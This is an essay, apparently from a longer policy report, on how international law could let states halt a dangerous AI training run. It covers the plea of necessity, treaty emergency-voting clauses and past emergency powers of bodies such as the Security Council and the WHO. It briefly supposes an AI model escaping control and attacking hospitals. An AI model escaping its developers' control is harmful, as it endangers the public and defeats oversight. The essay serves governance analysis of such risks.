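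A state has to meet all these conditions, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has. Suppose E refuses to stop its run and A disables the data centre remotely, without using force but in breach of E's sovereignty. The Danube judgment is a good guide to how a court would treat A, because it applied an earlier draft of the article with very similar wording.

The **essential interest** requirement is easy to meet. The International Court of Justice readily accepted Hungary's concern for its natural environment as an essential interest, and the interest doesn't have to be the state's survival. Protecting hospitals, a power grid or the population from an uncontrolled AI system would qualify.

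**Grave and imminent peril.** Hungary failed mainly on this condition. The Court required a peril "duly established at the relevant point in time", and fear of a possible one was not enough. Both governments had filed large amounts of scientific evidence, but the Court declined to decide whose was better. It did not need to, because the dangers were long-term and uncertain. A June 1989 report from Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had called for at least five years of monitoring before anyone could make a reliable forecast.

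A would have a strong case if E's model were already attacking A's hospitals. It would have a much weaker case if its experts thought the finished model might escape control, particularly if they had also written that they needed more tests to be sure. Such caveats are normal in AI research, and E's lawyers would quote them.

The judgment leaves one opening for a distant peril, which can count as imminent once it is established that the peril is certain and inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue something close to this about the danger from superintelligence. If a court accepted their argument, the plea would not fail merely because the disaster was years away. But the court would have to treat as established a claim that many AI researchers reject, so this opening is probably harder to use than it looks.

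The requirement is especially hard to meet for inspections. A would want to inspect E's run to find out whether it was dangerous, but the plea works only if the danger is already established, so A could not easily use it to excuse the inspection.

The act must be **the only way** to avert the danger. Hungary could have discharged gravel into the river to protect the riverbed, or purified the water for Budapest, and it didn't matter that purification would clearly have cost more. A court would similarly ask whether A could have disconnected its own networks, repaired the vulnerable software or taken the matter to the Security Council. A's case would be strong if these alternatives were useless against a fast-moving model, as they may be. But if the model is still in training and cannot yet reach anything outside its data centre, A would struggle to show that it had no other option.

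The Court never considered whether Hungary's conduct had seriously impaired an essential interest of the other state, because Hungary had already lost on other grounds. Stopping one commercial training run probably wouldn't seriously impair an essential interest of E. Disabling a data centre that also ran E's hospitals or air traffic control could. A narrow intervention is therefore easier to excuse than a broad one, although the developer may also find it easier to evade.

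An AI treaty could rule out a plea of necessity, either explicitly or by imposing duties plainly meant to hold during a crisis. A state's own conduct can also defeat the plea. Hungary had asked for slower construction in 1983 and faster construction in early 1989, then suspended the work three months later. The Court concluded that Hungary had helped bring about any state of necessity that existed. The states best able to stop a dangerous run are likely to have leading AI companies of their own. If A had sold E the chips or let its laboratories publish the method, E would have a reasonable argument that A contributed to the danger.

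Necessity also cannot excuse breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules from which states may never depart. The prohibition of aggression is the standard example. An airstrike on the data centre would therefore need a different justification, such as self-defence or authorisation by the Security Council.

All this assumes that a court eventually hears the case. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and got its judgment in 1997. In an AI emergency, A would have to decide within hours or days and might not learn for years whether its act was excused. The rules may still influence its decision, particularly if its lawyers expect to lose, but no one has to approve the act first.

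### Excuse and authority

A successful plea of necessity would excuse A without giving E any new duty, and A might still owe E compensation, as Hungary conceded in its own case. According to the International Court of Justice, a treaty may lie dormant while the necessity lasts, but the duty to comply revives as soon as the necessity ends. If the developer moved to a state outside the treaty, the parties could not impose duties on that state without its consent, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention.

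Slovakia, which took over Czechoslovakia's side of the case, made an argument that comes closer to creating authority. It argued that when one party makes a treaty impossible to apply literally, the other may apply it in the nearest available way. The Court didn't decide whether this principle exists, because even if it did, it could apply only within the limits of the treaty. Hungary had consented to diverting the Danube as part of a joint operation with shared benefits, so its consent did not authorise Czechoslovakia to divert the river alone.

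The same reasoning would apply to an AI treaty with joint inspections. If E blocked the joint team, A could not send a team of its own and present it as the closest substitute. A council also could not order a shutdown just because doing so would serve the treaty's purpose.

These doctrines excuse a state from its own duties but, with one partial exception, give nobody new authority over others. The exception is Article 60, which lets the other parties unanimously suspend E's rights under the treaty without E's consent. This power can only take rights away from E. Countermeasures add pressure on E to perform the duties it already has.

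An excuse may still be enough in practice. If A disables the data centre and a court later accepts its plea, the run has stopped, even though E never had a duty to stop it. An excuse would not be enough if A needed E's cooperation, for instance to find copies of the model or learn how the developer had trained it.

### Obtaining consent quickly

Since none of these doctrines binds E to anything new, the remaining routes all need its consent in some form. Article 25 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (unrelated to the Article 25 on necessity) allows states to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. States can do the same with an amendment. If all five states supported a lower cap, they could apply it from the day they adopted it, and their parliaments could ratify it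 later.

Provisional application therefore removes most of the delay described earlier, as long as the governments agree and their domestic law permits it. It doesn't overcome a government's objection. E could decline to take part. Unless the states had arranged otherwise, it could also agree and later end its participation by giving notice that it did not intend to become a party.

States used this method on a large scale to alter the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea before it took effect. Part XI of the 1982 convention set up an international regime for mining the deep seabed, to which industrialised countries in particular objected. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General began informal consultations in July 1990 that led to a separate agreement on 28 July 1994. The UN General Assembly adopted it as an agreement on "implementation", but it overrides Part XI wherever the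 two conflict, so it was in substance an amendment made outside the convention's amendment procedure.

States could apply the new agreement provisionally from 16 November 1994, when the convention itself took effect. The agreement had been adopted less than four months earlier and did not formally enter into force until July 1996. According to the text reproduced by i-law, a legal database, provisional application would have ended in November 1998 unless at least seven states from a specified group, five of them developed countries, had agreed to be bound.

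The simplified procedure in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) allowed states to consent partly through silence. A state that had already ratified the convention and then signed the agreement became bound twelve months after the agreement was adopted, unless it opted out in writing. Because signature was required, a government that had never responded could not become bound this way.

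This is probably the best precedent for bypassing an amendment procedure, but it is a poor model for a crisis. Negotiating the text took four years, and its main purpose was to make the treaty acceptable to states that had objected to it. An emergency cut in training would instead place a new burden on the state most likely to object.

### Inferring consent from practice

If the parties agree on what an existing provision means, they may not need new text. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties on interpretation, along with later practice that establishes such an agreement. All five states could quickly declare that "monitoring" includes visits to data centres, and normally no parliament would have to ratify the declaration.

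Practice is slower and harder to prove. It must show the agreement of all the parties, although silence can contribute in some circumstances (International Law Commission, 2018). If technical staff had visited data centres for years under a duty to monitor, and no government had protested, a court might well find that the parties had accepted the visits. A prompt protest from E would normally prevent that finding. Practice by only some of the parties can still help to interpret the treaty, but it carries less weight.

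Courts vary in how strictly they require a treaty's parties to agree on its interpretation. The European Court of Human Rights once relied on "practically universal" agreement even though two states may have been exceptions. Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal was stricter when it considered a booklet that claimed to reflect the common view of British and Chinese officials. It did not accept that the booklet's purpose was to interpret the treaty between the two countries.

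Interpretation also has limits. The International Law Commission presumes that parties intend their practice to interpret a treaty, not to amend it, and it excludes any manifest misapplication of the text. A council could plausibly read "monitor" to cover a visit, but reading it to cover an order to shut down a model would be close to writing a new treaty. If the council first adopted that reading in a crisis, it would have no earlier practice to support it.

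Practice has nevertheless changed how one important voting rule works. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's five permanent members for decisions that aren't procedural. On a literal reading, a permanent member could block a decision by abstaining. But from 1946 the Council treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle. South Africa challenged this practice when the Council asked the International Court of Justice to rule on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971), the Court rejected the challenge because the Council had long followed the practice consistently and UN members generally accepted it.

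The practice was about 25 years old by then. It moved the permanent members' veto from something like unanimity towards something like consensus. An AI council bound by a unanimity rule might adopt the same practice, which would stop an undecided member from accidentally blocking a decision. But if China or the United States voted against an emergency cut, the other members could not rely on the Namibia opinion to bypass that vote.

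## Existing treaties that bind states without unanimous consent

Several working treaties let a majority bind states that object, and some can do it within a year. The procedures that governments use regularly are for updating technical limits and don't require an emergency. Three treaties on money and oil supplies also have clauses that change the voting rules in a crisis, but their members have apparently never used them. In December 2025 the European Union used a treaty article on economic measures to replace a unanimous vote with a majority vote, and that decision is now before its courts.

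### Silence as consent in ship safety

The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets safety rules for merchant ships. Several sets of amendments to its 1960 predecessor never took effect because too few governments accepted them. The 1974 negotiators therefore agreed that amendments to most technical rules would take effect unless enough governments objected.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) circulates a proposed amendment six months before the vote. Under Article VIII of the convention, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces, two-thirds of the governments present and voting in the Maritime Safety Committee must approve the amendment, with at least a third of all parties present. Governments then have two years to object, unless the committee sets another period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than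 a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors, though any other government can exempt itself for up to a year. The copy on i-law shows that the convention's articles and the first chapter of its annex are harder to change, because two-thirds of the parties must expressly accept the new text.

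Eighteen months is therefore the normal minimum between adoption and entry into force. IMO guidance (in a copy from VIMAWA, Vietnam's maritime administration) also groups amendments into a four-year cycle, which delays many of them. In June 2025, for example, the committee adopted amendments that are deemed accepted on 1 July 2027 under the IMO resolution and will take effect in January 2028, about 30 months after adoption.

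In May 1994, a conference of the SOLAS parties agreed on a faster amendment procedure for exceptional circumstances. It cuts the shortest objection period from 12 months to six, so a change can take effect a year after adoption. Only a full conference of the parties can use it, because the treaty doesn't allow the committee to depart from the normal timetable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments held such a conference, which adopted a security code for ships and ports in December 2002. They still kept to the ordinary timetable, and the code took effect on 1 July 2004.

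Twelve months would be slow for AI in any case. If task horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in that time.

The right to opt out is also easier to tolerate in shipping, because ships have to call at foreign ports, where governments can turn away those that don't meet the standard. A developer in an objecting state could train a model above the limit and offer it abroad over the internet without passing any comparable check.

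### Changing a number in the Montreal Protocol

The Kigali Amendment was slow partly because it added new substances to the Montreal Protocol. For substances the protocol already covers, the parties can use a quicker procedure called an adjustment, which doesn't require ratification. An adjustment can change the size or timing of the required cuts, or the figures for how much each substance damages the ozone layer.

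The parties to the Montreal Protocol can act without an emergency, on the basis of scientific and technical assessments that they commission at least every four years. Under Article 2(9), in the text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, they must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting. If they exhaust all efforts at consensus without reaching agreement, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

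That two-thirds must also include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. Suppose 140 developing countries and 50 others vote. The developing countries have almost 74 per cent of the votes between them, but they cannot pass an adjustment unless at least 26 of the other 50 agree. In the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The London Amendment of 1990, in UNEP's text, replaced that test with the double majority. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

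An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after official notice unless the parties choose another date, according to the treaty text quoted with *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A government can avoid an adjustment only by leaving the protocol, which takes a year's notice.

Some adjustments change only a few words. One of the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* in 1995 replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that caps hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which were a substitute for more damaging gases. Other adjustments are substantial. In November 1992 the parties brought forward the end of chlorofluorocarbon consumption in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes this change, among other adjustments,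 as binding on all parties. It took effect ten months later, in September 1993.

A cut in a training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would be the same kind of change, so this is probably the best model for routine updates. The evidence for binding unwilling states is weaker than the text suggests, though. The parties seem to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, which means that nobody has tested whether an outvoted government would comply. (A US court has also denied domestic legal force to a different kind of Montreal decision.)

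### Adding the Novichok agents

An amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if any party votes against it. If it passes, every party that voted for it must then ratify it. Article XV provides a separate, faster route for technical and administrative changes to most of the annexes, and for all changes to the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection.

A proposal first goes to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who has up to 60 days to evaluate it. The organisation's Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends approval and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved and binds every party 180 days later. The whole process takes about 14 months if each stage uses its full time, although the Council can recommend a shorter final wait.

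An objection sends the decision to the conference of all parties, which tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, can approve the change by a two-thirds vote. The September 2025 draft AI treaty has no such fallback for its 90-day rule, and adding one would be one of the simplest improvements to the draft.

The convention's parties used this route after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the convention did not list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents that October, and the Executive Council recommended their proposal in January 2019. Russia objected and proposed its own list. In November 2019 the conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus, and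 the changes took effect in June 2020.

The process took about 20 months from the joint proposal. The possibility of losing a two-thirds vote may have encouraged Russia to bargain. But Russia also got some of its own chemicals listed, so this is not a clear example of a majority imposing a rule on a powerful state.

The delay did less harm than it might have because the convention already prohibited every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. Listing Novichoks added duties to declare them and accept inspections. An AI treaty with a similarly broad ban would depend less on quick updates to its thresholds, but inspectors would need a way to determine what a developer intended.

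### Emergency votes on loans and oil

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) lends to euro-area governments in financial trouble. It normally grants loans by mutual agreement, which works much like consensus. Article 4(4) of its 2012 treaty lowers the requirement to 85 per cent of the votes cast if the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that a failure to act urgently would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability.

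The emergency vote in the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) covers only decisions to grant or carry out financial assistance. These decisions do not expire, since a loan continues on its own terms, but the ESM must put money into a separate reserve to cover the added risk. An outvoted member is still bound, although its liability cannot exceed its share of the ESM's capital.

Votes in the ESM are proportional to capital contributions. Germany has more than a quarter of the votes, France about a fifth and Italy between a sixth and a fifth, so any of the three can block an emergency loan by voting no, while no smaller member can do so alone. When euro-area governments negotiated a third loan to Greece in July 2015, Finland's governing coalition included a party that opposed further lending, but Finland had less than two per cent of the votes and could not have stopped an emergency decision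 alone. Finland eventually agreed, and the ESM approved the loan by its normal procedure. No emergency vote appears ever to have taken place.

Article XXVII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s founding agreement allows the Fund's Executive Board to suspend certain listed provisions for up to a year in an emergency or unforeseen circumstances that threaten the Fund's activities. These are mainly the rules on how members borrow from the Fund and repay it, and the Fund can adopt temporary rules in their place. Suspension requires 85 per cent of the total voting power, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, has a veto. Because the threshold is a share of all votes, not just those cast, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

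The clause makes a suspension harder to start or extend than to end. The Board of Governors, on which every member sits, can extend a suspension once, for at most two more years, and only by another 85 per cent vote. The Executive Board can end it at any time by a simple majority. An outvoted member is bound while the suspension lasts but can leave the Fund immediately by giving notice.

The IMF seems never to have used this power, even when the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. After the United States stopped converting dollars into gold in August 1971, governments let their currencies float in breach of the Fund's agreement. At the time, the clause required a unanimous decision of the executive directors and allowed an initial suspension of just 120 days, so it was poorly suited to a crisis that lasted for years. Floating became lawful only in 1978, through an amendment that also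 introduced the present version of the clause.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries created after the 1973–74 oil crisis, goes furthest in making action the default. Its founding agreement provides for emergency measures when the members lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, at least seven per cent of their normal oil supply. The secretariat determines whether this threshold is met. A committee then has 48 hours to meet and check the data and another 48 to report, after which the Governing Board must meet within 48 hours. The measures go ahead unless a special majority of the Board decides otherwise within a further 48 hours.

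Members have 15 days to carry out the measures, so the process takes a little over three weeks from the finding. They must reduce consumption, draw on their reserves and share the available oil. Stopping a general activation takes 60 per cent of the votes weighted partly by oil consumption and roughly three-quarters of the votes that members hold equally. No single country has enough votes to do that, and a member that loses the vote has no right to opt out. Once supplies recover, a similar procedure ends the measures.

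Sweden tried to trigger the sharing system in 1979, during the shortage that followed the Iranian revolution, but the IEA did not activate it. Its members have instead agreed to release oil from their reserves together, as they did in 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022. These were voluntary political decisions, made without the reversed vote.

Nobody seems to have used the three emergency clauses, and it's hard to know why. They may be too drastic or too awkward. Or they may have an effect without being used, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise. Finland's position in 2015 is consistent with the second explanation but doesn't prove it, since Finland had other reasons to keep the euro area together.

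### The frozen Russian reserves

The EU froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 as a foreign-policy sanction. All 27 member governments had to renew the sanction every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have ended the freeze on about €210 billion by refusing once. On 12 December 2025 the Council of the European Union, where the governments vote, removed that risk by adopting *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), which prohibits any transfer of the reserves.

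The regulation relies on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Council, on a proposal from the Commission, to take "measures appropriate to the economic situation" in a spirit of solidarity. The article's only example is a severe difficulty in the supply of certain products, notably energy. It doesn't define an emergency or set a time limit. The Council can act by a qualified majority of 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Parliament has no vote because the article allows the Council to act outside the legislative procedures, as the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), explains.

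The Council had to connect the freeze to Europe's economy to treat it as an economic measure. It found that the median member state's growth in 2022 and 2023 had been 1.9 percentage points below the pre-war forecast, and that governments had spent more than €365 billion cushioning high energy prices. The Council reasoned that Russia would spend any reserves it got back on the war and on sabotage and cyberattacks inside the EU, which would damage the economy further. The European Commission argued in its proposal that the new measure and the existing sanctions had different aims and complemented each other.

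Hungary and Slovakia objected, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the step unlawful. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the permanent freeze remains mainly a matter of foreign policy, so the Council used a power that the treaties had not given it for this purpose. The history supports this objection, because the reserves were already frozen as a sanction and the most important change was to the vote needed to keep them frozen. But the war did real economic damage, and a single measure can have more than one purpose. A court would probably have to decide which purpose was the main one.

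Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta supported the decision but reportedly put on record that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy, according to Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*. He also warns that outvoted governments might retaliate by vetoing other decisions. Article 122 is already used more often than it once was. Kreilinger counts five regulations based on it in the 12 years to 2022, six in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025.

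The Council describes the freeze as temporary but gave it no end date. It is meant to last until Russia stops the war, pays enough reparations to rebuild Ukraine without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious economic risk. The Council must then amend the regulation on a proposal from the Commission, which must complete its first review by 31 December 2026. Before December 2025, a single government could end the freeze by not agreeing to renew it. Ending it now takes the votes of at least 15 countries, according to Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court*, so a minority can keep it in place indefinitely.

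No court is known to have ruled on the regulation. In February 2026 the Russian central bank asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing among other things that the Council had bypassed unanimity. The case was still pending on 6 October, and the court had just allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief to support the Council, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Hungary has brought its own challenge, listed in the Council of the European Union's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026).

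Hungary lost a related case in September 2026 over the use of revenue from the frozen assets to support Ukraine's armed forces. The General Court (2026) held that it had no jurisdiction because the decision was directly related to political or strategic choices in foreign policy. Although the judgment did not concern Article 122, it suggests that the Council could not easily present the freeze as economic policy and also claim the exemption from review that protects foreign-policy choices.

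The European Parliament is in a similar dispute over SAFE, a defence-loan scheme that the Council adopted under Article 122 in May 2025. A note from the Council of the European Union (2025) records the Parliament's argument that the scheme is really industrial policy and belongs under a different treaty article. But the Parliament asked the court to keep the scheme running until judgment, according to its *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. Judges may face the same difficulty with an AI measure that they consider unlawful but are afraid to stop.

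### Which features suit an AI treaty

The ESM and the IEA both separate deciding whether an emergency exists from voting on how to respond. Under the two draft AI treaties, the Director-General makes both decisions. An AI treaty could instead require two independent technical bodies to agree on the risk, as the ESM does with the Commission and the central bank. This would cause some delay, and one body could block a justified measure.

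The IMF's list of provisions that can be suspended is also worth copying, since states can see in advance which of their rights they could lose. Its rule that ending a suspension takes fewer votes than starting one is worth copying too, and the EU freeze shows what can happen without such a rule. Reversing the default, as the IEA does, would work best if emergency measures expired after a short time.

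The IEA's trigger is harder to adapt. Governments can measure a seven per cent loss of oil supply, even if they argue about the data, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. A treaty could use computing power as a substitute. That would show when a developer had exceeded a limit, but not whether the limit was still set at the right level, and an emergency clause is needed mainly to correct outdated limits.

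Weighted voting would not remove the great powers' vetoes. If votes were allocated by the number of advanced AI chips in each country and decisions required 85 per cent of the votes, the United States would almost certainly have a veto, and China might have one too. A possible alternative is the Montreal Protocol's double majority, which would require separate majorities among the states that have most of the chips and among all other states. This would remove a national veto only if the chip-rich group were large enough to outvote one of its own members, and neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to accept such an arrangement.

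The most serious difference between these treaties and an AI agreement is who has to carry out the decision. The ESM and IMF mostly decide what to do with money they already control. The EU did not need Hungary's help to keep the Russian reserves frozen, because most of them were in Belgium, which supported the regulation. In an AI emergency, the state most likely to be outvoted would be the one with the data centre, which would also have to carry out the decision.

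The EU has tried to impose that kind of duty under another emergency article of its treaty. In September 2015 the Council voted by qualified majority to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, over the objections of Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2017, but Hungary took in nobody under the scheme. In April 2020, more than two years after the scheme had expired, the court ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law. If an EU member can ignore a lawful emergency decision for that long, a new AI council could not count on a nuclear power to obey one.

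### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Trigger | Decision | Scope and duration | Objectors | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS | None; exceptional circumstances for the 1994 shortcut | Two-thirds, then silence | Technical rules; permanent | Can opt out | Regular; ordinary timetable even after 2001 attacks |
| Montreal adjustments | Scientific assessment | Consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | Limits on listed substances; permanent | Bound | Regular, apparently always by consensus |
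| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | Council recommendation and silence, or conference vote by two-thirds | Technical annexes; permanent | Can force a conference vote, then bound | Novichoks, 2019 |
| ESM | Finding by Commission and central bank | 85% of votes cast | Financial assistance; length of the loan | Bound; large members can veto | None known |
| IMF Article XXVII | Emergency threatening the Fund's activities | 85% of all votes | Listed provisions; one year, plus up to two | Bound; US can veto | None known |
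| IEA | 7% loss of oil supply | Automatic unless a special majority stops it | Oil saving and sharing; until supply recovers | Bound; no single veto | Formal system never activated |
| EU Article 122(1) | Economic situation | Qualified majority | Economic measures; no fixed limit | Bound; can sue | Russian reserves, 2025 |

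## What happened when international bodies took emergency powers

In the six best-studied cases of international bodies taking new powers in a crisis, no body gave up its new power altogether. Four of the powers became permanent, and critics won limits on how the other two could be used. The founding treaties had not clearly granted any of the six powers, unlike those in the emergency clauses described in the previous section. An older case at the United Nations is more relevant to unanimity rules, because the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, acted to get round a veto.

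### Getting round the veto in 1950

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council could recommend military help only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could veto further action. That November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the United States had promoted. Under the resolution, the Assembly can recommend collective measures if a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to the peace. It can recommend armed force only if there has been a breach of the peace or act of aggression. An emergency session can meet within 24 hours, at the request of a majority of UN members or by a procedural vote in the Council, which can't be vetoed.

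The resolution did not let the Assembly give orders. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council action over their joint attack with Israel on Egypt. The Assembly met in emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. The force entered Egypt with the government's consent and left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew that consent. In March 2022, 141 states voted in another emergency session to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia kept its forces there.

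The Soviet Union refused to pay for the force in Egypt or a later one in the Congo, and France refused to pay for the Congo force. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether members had to share these costs. In its 1962 Certain Expenses opinion, the Court answered yes by nine votes to five. It reasoned that the Charter gives the Security Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which leaves some for the Assembly. Only the Council can order coercive action against a state, but the force in Egypt was not coercive, because Egypt had agreed to it. The Court also presumed that an action is within the UN's powers if it is appropriate for achieving one of the UN's stated purposes.

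That presumption would help an AI agency that had stretched its mandate defend itself in court, but not stop a training run in a state that refused to halt it. The Assembly could recommend that nobody sell chips to that state, and could send inspectors if the state let them in.

The Soviet Union and France still did not pay after the opinion, and the United States threatened to invoke the Charter rule under which members in arrears lose their votes. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly held most of its 1964–65 session without formal votes. The United States then dropped its threat.

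### Authority leaps

In *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen uses the term "authority leap" for an international body's sudden and open expansion of its power in a crisis. He contrasts this with mission creep, in which officials gradually take on extra tasks and governments barely notice. In a leap, the body takes over tasks that belong to other institutions, overrides rights of the states or people it governs, and justifies both as necessary to deal with the crisis. International bodies have no police to enforce their decisions, so Kreuder-Sonnen thinks a leap needs at least the tacit consent of the most powerful member states.

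Uniting for Peace only partly fits this definition. The Assembly took on a task that the Charter gives mainly to the Council, but it could only make recommendations, and one of the two most powerful members opposed the resolution.

In a book from the same year, Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, compares two cases from each of three organisations.

| Body and crisis | Power it took | What became of the power |
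|---|---|---|
| Security Council, terrorism after 2001 | Making general laws for all states | Kept and reused |
| Security Council, terrorism after 2001 | Freezing suspects' assets without a hearing | Kept, with independent review added |
| World Health Organization (WHO), SARS in 2003 | Issuing travel warnings without the affected states' consent | Written into the health regulations in 2005 |
| WHO, swine flu in 2009 | Declaring a pandemic on secret advice | Kept, with more open procedures |
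| EU, euro crisis from 2010 | Imposing reforms in exchange for loans | Made permanent |
| European Central Bank (ECB), euro crisis from 2010 | Supporting governments by buying their bonds | Kept and expanded |

These cases do not establish that two-thirds of emergency powers become permanent. In the article, which covers three of them, Kreuder-Sonnen says he picked very different organisations to show that leaps are a general phenomenon, and he accepts that this selection cannot show when they occur. In every case the body took a power. Vabulas (2020), reviewing the book in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, asks about the crises in which international bodies failed to act, and suggests listing every occasion on which they could have taken emergency powers. None of the cases involves AI, or an order to a powerful state to stop something it wanted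 to do.

### The Security Council after 2001

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373. It required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls, with no end date. The Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts, but this was general legislation. Much of it came from a 1999 treaty that only a minority of states had ratified, so the Council was imposing rules on governments that had not yet accepted them. Colombia's deputy ambassador, whose country then had a seat on the Council, later suggested that nobody would have dared "to say anything in that moment".

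Lawyers disagree about whether the Council had this power. Its permanent members have always maintained that the Charter's provisions on threats to the peace gave it the authority. Critics reply that those provisions allow the Council to act against a specific threat, but not to make general laws for all countries.

The Council legislated again in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private actors. It is probably the closest precedent for a Council resolution on frontier AI, because it obliges every government to control a dangerous technology in private hands before anyone has misused it. Brazil, India, Pakistan and other states objected to the Council making law, but they won only small changes to the text. When the Council passed a similar resolution on foreign terrorist fighters in 2014, hardly any government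 complained.

Part of the reason may be that Resolution 1540 placed so little burden on governments. Monika Heupel argues this in *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), a collection of short essays. The committee that oversees the resolution copied reporting procedures that states already knew from other treaties, and it gave outside organisations and academics a role. The Security Council also never punished deliberate non-compliance, and some states went years without submitting reports that had been due within six months. Heupel adds that states have accepted Council legislation in only a few areas, all connected with terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

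A resolution on AI could not be as lenient as Resolution 1540. If a few states neglect their paperwork on nuclear materials, controls in other states still do some good, but a single state with enough chips could make a limit on AI training fail. Governments would also have more reason to resist a resolution that the Security Council meant to enforce, so their acceptance of Resolution 1540 is weak evidence that they would accept one on AI.

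The Council's blacklists required states to freeze the assets of anyone it listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and the people listed had no right to a hearing or an appeal. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman listed in October 2001, challenged the EU regulation that froze his assets in Europe. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because he had never had a chance to answer the evidence. The court made clear that the EU could not carry out a listing that violated basic rights, though it did not rule on the Council's own resolutions. This mattered because the Council depended on the EU to freeze assets in Europe. The EU listed Kadi again, and he won again in 2010 and, on appeal, in 2013.

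The Security Council gave way in stages. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a committee member refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012, 11 years after he was added.

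*International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's E-International Relations summary of his book, notes that the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep the blacklists as they were. A court with no authority over the Council forced the change because it could stop the Council's decisions from being carried out in Europe. Courts in a country that makes advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, could have similar influence over an AI council. That would protect people from abuse, but one national court could also hold up a justified order.

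### The WHO in two epidemics

Before 2003 the WHO's binding regulations covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and it could publicise an outbreak only with information that the affected government had approved. Proposals for wider rules had made little progress since the mid-1990s. Then SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, spread from China. In March 2003 the WHO, under Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland, issued a global alert. It publicly criticised China for withholding information, and from April it advised people to postpone travel to parts of China, Canada and Taiwan. Nobody had authorised it to give this advice, and the affected governments protested. SARS killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have caught it. Most governments regarded the WHO's response as a success.

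The WHO lifted its last SARS travel warning in June 2003, so the emergency measures lasted less than three months. In 2005 member states made the power to issue such measures permanent by rewriting the regulations to cover any serious international health threat and authorizing the Director-General to declare an emergency. The same could happen under the draft AI treaties, because their thirty-day sunset limits how long each measure lasts but not the power to issue it. An AI council could end up with much more authority than it began with, even if every order lapsed on time.

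Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, argue that a standing power to declare emergencies creates an "emergency trap". A body that has this power faces fewer obstacles to declaring the next emergency and more pressure to do so. Their example is the WHO's response to swine flu in 2009. In April, Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on the advice of a committee. The WHO kept the committee members' names secret, except for the chair's. In early May, it removed from its website the criterion that a pandemic causes "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In June it declared a pandemic, although the outbreak was no more severe than ordinary seasonal flu.

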